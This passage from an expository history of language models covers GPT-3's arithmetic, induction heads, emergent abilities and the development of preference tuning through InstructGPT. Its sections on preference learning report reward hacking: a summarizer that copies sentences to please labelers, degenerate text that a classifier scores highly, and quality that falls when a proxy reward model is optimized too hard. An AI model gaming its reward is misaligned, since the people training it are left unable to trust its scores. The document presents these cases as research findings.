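The largest model does not seem to have simply memorized the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written either with a plus sign or with the word "plus", and found only 17 of them. The model's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, since it often did not carry a 1. It still got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right.

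The loss continued to follow Kaplan and colleagues' power law for compute over two further orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. Brown and colleagues had also been right that larger models would make better use of examples. But their hypothesis was not about arithmetic in particular, and a reader could not have deduced from the losses of all eight models which of them could add.

### Induction heads

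Nobody designed a part of GPT-3 to learn from examples in its prompt. The best account of how transformers do this came two years later from researchers at Anthropic, several of whom had worked on GPT-3. A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that each select other positions in the text and copy information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a particular pair of heads is responsible for much of in-context learning.

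Suppose a story mentions "Inspector Zelinka" and the word "Inspector" has just appeared again several pages later. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

1. When the model first processes "Zelinka", a head in an early layer copies information from the token before it. The model's internal representation of "Zelinka" now includes the fact that "Inspector" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Inspector", a head in a later layer searches the earlier text for a position that carries this information, and finds "Zelinka".
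3. The later head, called the induction head, copies "Zelinka" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The rule is "if B followed A earlier in the text, predict B after A again". Unlike a stored table of common word pairs, it works for any A and B, including a name that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

This explains copying, but a few-shot prompt seldom contains the answer. Olsson and colleagues proposed that larger models use a looser version, which finds something similar to A and predicts something similar to B. In a list of English words with their French translations, the head might match the current English word with earlier English words and attend to the translations that followed them. That would make a French word more likely, but other parts of the network would have to supply the right one.

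"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers throughout training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the model suddenly became much better at using its context. The paper measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Changing the network's design so that induction heads could form earlier made the improvement come earlier too. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the benefit of context.

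For large models, the evidence in 2022 was mostly correlational. Later experiments have strengthened part of it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in models that were predicting artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and got much worse in one with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. But these sequences suit induction heads well, and few-shot tasks may depend on something else. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that few-shot performance depends on a different set of heads, which they call function vector heads.

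Researchers can now predict when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models with many different settings for *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They found that the timing depends on the batch size B, the number of passages the model processes before each update of its weights, and on the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage:

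$$\text{updates before induction heads form}\approx\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens in each update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, it gives only about 390 updates but about 820 million tokens, because each update uses much more text. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

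Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text, because they are useful only if pairs of tokens recur within a passage and the first token reliably predicts the second. When Aoyama and colleagues used contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which seldom contain a repeated pair, the heads never formed. With longer contexts, the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that longer contexts delay them. It cites earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who found that in-context learning depended on similar items appearing in clusters, as they do in natural language.

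This is an advance in prediction, because researchers can calculate before training starts when an internal change will happen. But it came five years after GPT-3, and it can't explain the arithmetic scores. Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens of training in models of every size, so the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which could hardly add, almost certainly had them.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

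GPT-3 was trained on so much of the web that it is hard to be sure any task was new to it. One way around this is to train a model on text written before the task existed. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, trained a 13-billion-parameter "vintage" model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a model with the same design on modern web pages.

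They gave vintage and modern models problems from HumanEval, the programming test OpenAI used in its forecast for GPT-4. The prompts included a few randomly chosen functions in Python, a language that dates from about 1990. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than those trained on the web, but they solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly with model size.

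All their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it partly understood inverse functions. A single success of this kind is weak evidence, because with 100 attempts per problem, a model that copied the example and changed it at random might also sometimes find the answer.

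The experiment shows that a model that has read no code can combine the pattern in the prompt with what it learned from older text. This is evidence against the idea that a model can write code from examples only by recalling similar code from its training. The experiment doesn't show that this ability extends very far, and the gap between the vintage and modern models suggests that most of a modern model's programming skill depends on having read programs.

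The conclusion also depends on the training text really being old. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, so some later text had slipped through. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model with a cutoff of 1913, and notes that scanned books often carry modern additions, including library stamps, web addresses and fragments of web page code. A few such fragments contain far less about programming than a Python course does, but nobody can rule out that talkie saw some text from the computer age.

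Vintage models also show that GPT-2's kind of general ability does not require web text. In Luo and colleagues' tests, talkie got 55.8% on a set of easy school science questions and 49.8% on choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 50.8% and 48.8% for the largest GPT-2. Talkie is more than eight times as large, so the comparison somewhat overstates the value of the old text.

### Are the jumps real?

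*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) examined the contrast between loss and abilities. It argued that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because a developer can calculate how much the loss will improve for a given amount of money. But any one task is such a tiny part of all text that performance on it can change abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly. The paper compared this to the weather, where the average temperature of a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

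The paper gave two examples besides GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little as their size grew about a hundredfold, but then the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

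Some abilities may also go unnoticed because nobody has tried the right prompt. A company used GPT-3 to run a fantasy role-playing game, AI Dungeon, and players found they could steer it into discussing any subject. A developer who tests a model on fifty tasks therefore learns little about the thousands of others its users will try.

Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many more such cases and called them emergent abilities. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* on Windows on Theory, describes these as abilities that stay at a trivial level and then rise sharply at a point nobody knows how to predict.

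Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the task. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 9,134 and a model writes 9,135. Exact-match scoring gives the model no credit, the same as for an unrelated answer. If researchers instead count the wrong characters, scores improve gradually with model size. Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each week of training, but goes from almost never clearing the hurdle to almost always clearing it within a short time.

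A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If a task has k steps, each with an independent probability p of success, and every step must be right, then

$$P(\text{task})=p^{k}=e^{-kL},\qquad L=-\ln p$$

where L is the loss on a single step, in nats. Suppose the success rate per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The chance of completing a ten-step task then goes from 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Meanwhile the loss per step has fallen only from 0.22 to 0.05 nats. For a task with fifty steps, the same improvement takes the success rate from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13.

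We can try this on GPT-3's three-digit sums. If the model has to get three digits right, each with the same independent probability, then the probability per digit is the cube root of the score: 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. (About half the answers have a fourth digit, but it is always 1.) From 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, the score rises ninefold, while the probability per digit only about doubles. That is still much steeper than the earlier rise of ten percentage points, which took a more than fiftyfold increase in model size. The assumption is crude, because carrying links the digits, but the result suggests that all-or-nothing scoring explains much of this jump, though not all of it.

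Barak agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues about the metrics but thinks that some emergent abilities are real. In his view, the jump comes from the task itself, and replacing the metric only hides it. Many useful tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require many steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result. A nearly right answer is useless to someone who needs a correct sum or a working program.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that something usually improves gradually beneath a jump, so a forecaster who measures the right thing might see the jump coming. Barak objects that people often don't know how to break a task into predictable steps until a model has already solved it, so a smooth metric found in 2023 for a jump in 2020 would have been considerably harder to choose in 2019.

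### Forecasting task scores from smaller models

GPT-3's own scores allow a rough test of how well a forecaster could have done. Suppose someone had the results of the seven smaller models and fitted a straight line to each task's score against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extending the lines to 175 billion parameters gives these forecasts:

| Few-shot task | Forecast | GPT-3's score |
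|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 76 | 73 |
| TriviaQA | 88 | 71 |
| Two-digit addition | 54 | 100 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 32 | 67 |
| Three-digit addition | 8 | 80 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The forecast for the SuperGLUE average is quite good, as one would expect for an average over eight tests. The forecasts for the individual tasks are worse: far too high for TriviaQA and far too low for addition. A curve that levels off would fix the TriviaQA forecast but make the addition forecast worse, and the smaller models' scores give little indication of whether progress on a given task will speed up or slow down. The line also correctly predicts that GPT-3 won't be able to reverse words, but a forecaster would have had no more reason to trust that prediction than the one for three-digit addition, where the smaller models did almost as badly.

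Much of the difficulty comes from the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. One at 50 billion would have made the rise in arithmetic easier to foresee. But extra models don't always help. Applied to the six models up to 6.7 billion parameters, the same method predicts that the 13-billion model will get 12% of two-digit sums right. It got 55.5%, although it was only twice as large as the 6.7-billion model.

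OpenAI's more successful forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered an ability that could already be measured in smaller models, and it left out the hardest problems. Neither condition holds for an ability that smaller models lack altogether. Barak concludes that a developer who can calculate a model's exact loss may still be unable to tell which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can solve.

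## Learning from human preferences, from simulated robots to text summaries

GPT-3 could do many tasks if someone found the right prompt, but its training rewarded only likely text, whether or not it was useful to a reader. Preference tuning, which later helped fix this, came out of research on robots and video games. Its developers wanted to train machines on tasks whose goals are hard to write down.

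In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Somebody has to supply the rule that calculates the reward. In a video game the reward can be the score, but it isn't clear what rule would teach a robot to scramble an egg. A rule that looks sensible can also reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up could earn more by emptying its bag and picking up the same dirt again. Most people can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one, though, so several groups tried to get the reward from human judgements.

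### Forerunners

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) described a program that learned Tetris from a person who watched it play and signalled approval or disapproval. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that practised alone. Earlier programs, such as a character called Cobot in an online text world, had used people's reactions directly as the reward. TAMER instead learned to predict the trainer's reaction to each possible action and chose the action with the highest predicted approval, so it could carry on after the trainer left. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) pointed out that some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter, are too hard for most people to demonstrate, but people can still judge how well a program does them.

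Other researchers replaced approval signals with comparisons. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method for learning behaviour from preferences in 2011 and followed it with *APRIL* (2012). A person compared whole runs of a program, and the method was used to find a reward that would explain the choices. The researchers assumed that this reward was a weighted sum of features they had coded by hand, and they tested the method on small tasks.

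The statistics were much older. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that turns paired comparisons into scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two options, then

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_B-r_A}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

In preference tuning, the reward model produces the scores. Suppose it gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being the one a person prefers. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31 nats. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31 nats, and training makes a larger change to the reward model, lowering A's score and raising B's. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, with the person's choice in place of the next token. After thousands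 of comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that nobody has judged.

Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. We therefore can't tell from a single score whether an output is good in absolute terms.

### Atari games and a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined these ideas with the much larger neural networks that had recently learned to play Atari games. Contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. Meanwhile, the program practised using the reward model's current scores, and the reward model learned from the contractors' latest choices. The software selected pairs on which three versions of the reward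 model disagreed, because the contractors' choices on those pairs seemed likely to be the most informative.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robot tasks, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the score, after 700 comparisons. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The program beat ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. On Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

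They then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They had built the method for tasks like this, because a person can recognize a backflip without being able to write a formula for one or steer a robot through it.

Human judgement was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

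When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, however, the reward model learned just part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. New comparisons of the program's current behaviour corrected such mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had already considered the basic approach, and presented their contribution as making it work at a larger scale. Three months later, another group published *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extended Knox and Stone's method. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play Atari's Bowling, and every program ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and several colleagues, proposed reward modelling as a general research direction for getting AI systems to do what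 their users want.

### Tuning GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The team, which included Alec Radford and Paul Christiano, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They also built the reward model from GPT-2, because a network has to understand language to judge it.

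The reward model reads a prompt x and a complete answer y and gives the pair one score, r(x, y). The language model then trains to maximize

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model in training produces text that the original model would be unlikely to produce. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty in 2017 for generating music.

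Suppose the task is to continue a story cheerfully, the answer is 24 tokens long, and β is 0.1. A pleasant, ordinary continuation gets a score of 3, and training has made it 20 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, which leaves a total of 2.7. Now suppose a string of happy-sounding nonsense gets a score of 8, and the new model writes it every time. If the original model gave each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 100,000, the penalty is 0.1 × 24 × 11.5, or about 27.6, and the total is −19.6, far below the ordinary continuation's 2.7.

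In one test, Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty and replaced the human judges with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Whatever the story was about, the model continued it with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated as 99.97% likely to be positive.

With the penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

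If one answer scores 0.2 higher than another and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e², or about 7.4. Tuning reweights answers that the pretrained model could already write, so an answer that the pretrained model would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is far higher than the others'.

In the real experiments, labelers picked the best of four outputs. The simpler tasks were to continue a passage from a novel in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After the model was tuned on 5,000 human choices for each style, labelers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Another 15,000 choices made no clear difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the task needed so little data because pretrained models already represent sentiment, as Radford's work on product reviews had shown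 in 2017.

Summarization was harder, and the team collected 60,000 labeler choices for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles. The next table shows the share of texts for which labelers preferred the tuned model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| The summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

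It was suspicious that the model beat human writers but lost to the first three sentences of the text. The model had learned to copy: 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries came word for word from the original text. The researchers had told labelers to penalize false statements but hadn't mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each from the original GPT-2.

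Labelers preferred the copies to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labelers were probably just checking for copied text, which is quick to do. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only about 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The model had learned what labelers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

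A programming mistake showed this even more clearly. One night a change to the code reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing only the reward would probably have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the model kept writing natural English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible rating. Raters judging the cheerful style had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

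### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the problem with the labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. Labelers now agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves.

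They also used larger models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They first trained each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and tuned the summarizer to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting from the model they had started with.

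Labelers preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which labelers tended to like, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had been tuned only on Reddit posts.

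"Better than human" here means better than summaries written by Reddit users. Labelers gave only 23% of those the top mark for overall quality, compared with 45% of the larger tuned model's. The result still illustrates why comparisons help. A model that imitates people learns to reproduce their careless work along with their best. Training on comparisons can make a model better than any of its examples, as long as people can recognize the improvement.

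The comparison with imitation was not entirely fair, because Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to pay labelers to spend as much time writing excellent summaries for the imitation model to copy as they spent comparing summaries. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much from the care put into the data.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Theory did predict one problem with this method: a program will exploit a flawed measure of success if it optimizes the measure hard enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Economists and social scientists know a version of it as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." John Schulman of OpenAI warned on the podcast Manifold in 2019 that one can optimize for something reasonable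 and get something unwanted.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen when they tuned several models against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until people's preferences were negatively correlated with the reward model's scores. A post about a colleague who watched Netflix all day produced a summary that began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement" and ended "pls halp". Summaries of quite different posts contained many of the same phrases.

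Measuring the effect properly would require a huge number of human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimized language models to score well on the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

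They measured how far a model had moved by the average of ln(π/ρ) over its answers, known as the KL divergence. If d is the square root of this number, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α and β are now fitted constants. The formula on the right is for reinforcement learning. The one on the left is for a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain from best-of-n would peak at 1.0 when n is about 150. At n = 60,000 it would be down to 0.66, even though the proxy's score would still be rising.

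Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000. It still fit, so it had correctly forecast how much damage further optimization would do, although over a much shorter range than the forecast for GPT-4's loss. The peaks rose smoothly with the size of the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size did little better than chance.

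Gao and colleagues also found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores after moving almost the same distance from their starting points, even though a larger model might be expected to find flaws in the reward model more easily. The penalty for drift acted like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the original model the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this finding about the penalty might depend on their settings.

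In the simplest mathematical version of Goodhart's law, the true score wouldn't have declined. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average in true score. Selecting harder on the proxy raises the true score by less than the proxy score, but never lowers it. Since the true score did fall, the proxy's errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise, for example by growing as the answers became stranger. Theorists could therefore warn that trouble was likely, but researchers had to run experiments to find out when it would start.

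Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied newer methods that tune a language model directly on comparisons. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted this pattern well, though another simple curve fitted about equally well. These laws still don't account for the amount of preference data, because Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect.

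### What a reward model inherits

A reward model is supposed to represent the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, but it starts as a pretrained language model and retains some of what it learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score the possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

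Reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement and independence more than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships more. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love".

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave these words before any preference tuning. They also used the formula for the best policy in reverse. If tuning multiplies a model's probabilities according to a reward, the ratio between any two models' probabilities implies a reward that would turn one into the other. The reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol,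 lowest for "Love".

They then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and was "surprisingly durable" as the amount of preference data grew. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the effect was medium-sized. But it means that two companies with the same labelers and comparisons can end up rewarding somewhat different things because they started from different base models. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in the first years of preference tuning.

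### How much was foreseeable?

By the end of 2017, every part of the method existed. Bradley and Terry's formula was 65 years old, TAMER had used a learned model of human approval, and Akrour's group had inferred rewards from comparisons. Jaques and colleagues had used the penalty. Schulman, Radford and three others had just published PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that both of OpenAI's papers on text used. *Deep TAMER* appeared at nearly the same time, which suggests that combining these parts for robots was fairly predictable.

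Applying preference learning to open-ended text was less predictable, because it required a language model that was already good. A choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits, so the 60,000 choices behind one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers conveyed at most 15 kilobytes, about as much as five pages of plain text. That is too little to teach a network English. Training on the choices could only select among things the network had learned in pretraining, and few people had expected it to learn so much there. Schulman told Manifold that it was "very surprising — to me at least" how well GPT-2 performed tasks without specific training.

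In 2020, once such models existed, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their method could work for "any task where humans can compare samples", including dialogue and question answering. OpenAI's InstructGPT supported this claim two years later. Stiennon and colleagues also expected comparisons to be more useful than demonstrations where good demonstrations take great skill or time. They didn't predict when the benefit would come or how large it would be.

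Christiano (2023) later defended this line of research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In the comments, he and a critic argued about whether others would have done it anyway. The critic pointed out that the only other leading laboratory to have built its own version was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that he was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF", and thought Schulman's team would have developed it or something equally good. He also admitted that he had been badly wrong about methods in which models help people to judge, for example by debating each other. He had expected these to start working with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need.

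The critic is right about Anthropic, since colleagues who change employers are not independent discoverers. But Florian Böhm and colleagues also published a summarizer tuned on a learned model of human ratings in September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues. They used ratings of only 2,500 summaries and worked on a smaller scale. Neither group could have copied the other's results, so someone would very probably have thought of tuning text on human judgements around then without OpenAI. It is much harder to say whether anyone else would soon have paid for tens of thousands of careful comparisons and applied them to the largest available models.

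## InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI later paid for such comparisons itself. In March 2022 it described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow written requests, and on 30 November it released ChatGPT. To get an answer from GPT-3, users had to write a passage that the answer would plausibly continue. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, other groups also tried several ways of sparing users this work.

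### An assistant made from a prompt

The simplest way to make a language model act as an assistant was to prompt it, without changing its weights. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, put the same 4,600-word text before every request. The text consisted of 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply.

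Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before they had any tests to optimize for. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt suggested. A model trained on a great deal of text about conscientious people can presumably predict how such a person would respond to a request for help building a bomb.

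The prompt made small models worse at programming, probably by confusing them, but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it. Larger models also behaved less harmfully with the prompt. Askell and colleagues found this "mildly encouraging but unsurprising", because earlier work had shown that larger models learn more from context. But they wrote that prompting might go further than they had initially expected.

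They also expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model only imitates an honest assistant, so it might imply that it can book a flight when it cannot. ChatGPT's developers later had to correct almost the same fault.

### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tried instruction tuning on existing data. They took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis and wrote about ten instructions for each, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They then trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the result and called it FLAN. The team included Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, who had pretrained LSTMs in 2015.

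To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into 12 types of task, left one type out of the tuning, and tested the model on that type. With the best of its instructions, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw any solved examples. Tuning on the same data without the instructions worked much worse. Instruction tuning helped little when a task already looked like ordinary text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly involved finishing a sentence or paragraph.

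Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models. Tuning improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unfamiliar tasks, but surprisingly, it made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggested that a small model might use up its capacity on the 40 or so tasks in the tuning data and have none left for following new instructions.

A month later, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reported the opposite. Their model, T0, had only 11 billion parameters but matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task left out of its tuning. A version with 3 billion parameters improved too. Webson and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference but tested neither. T0's base model was trained first to fill in hidden text, as BERT was, and only later to predict the next token. T0's instructions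 were also more varied, because 36 volunteers had written them. In one, the model had to act as a website administrator and decide whether to merge two similar questions.

FLAN and T0 are a good example of simultaneous discovery. The two teams used largely the same method at the same time, although Mishra and colleagues had already tried it on narrower tasks. A forecaster who read only the FLAN paper in September 2021 could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that following instructions takes tens of billions of parameters.

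### Anthropic's preference-tuned assistant

Anthropic next added preference tuning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to talk with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn the workers saw two replies and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

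Judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness tended to conflict, so a reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A reward model trained on both could learn to favour helpful replies in most cases and polite refusals in the rest, and larger models did this better.

Bai and colleagues skipped the stage in which a model imitates answers written by people. They started from a model they had trained to predict text as if the 2021 prompt came before it. Then they tuned it on comparisons, gave the new version to the crowdworkers to collect more comparisons, and repeated the process about once a week. On standard tests given without solved examples, tuning made small models worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. This resembles FLAN's result, though here the tuning data were preferences.

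The paper came out a month after OpenAI's, and it shows that the demonstrations OpenAI used were not essential.

### How OpenAI made InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method of the summarization papers to whatever tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Most of the requests came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try out models. People seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so the labelers wrote the first requests themselves, and OpenAI used these to train an early model that customers could instruct.

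OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Training had three stages:

| Stage | What the labelers did | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Wrote a good answer to each prompt | 13,000 |
| Reward model | Ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt | 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing; the reward model scored the answers | 31,000 |

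Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A labeler who ranks four answers has compared six pairs, and one who ranks nine has compared 36. The reward model learned from these pairs by the method described in the previous section, and the last stage again penalized drifting too far from the earlier model.

During the first stage, the loss on answers held back from training began to rise after one pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues still made 16 passes, because labelers preferred the resulting models. The loss, which scaling laws predict well, was no longer a reliable guide to quality at this stage.

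In the main result, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though GPT-3 was much better at predicting text. According to the law for model size that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted, GPT-3's loss on ordinary text should have been about 30% lower than the smaller model's.

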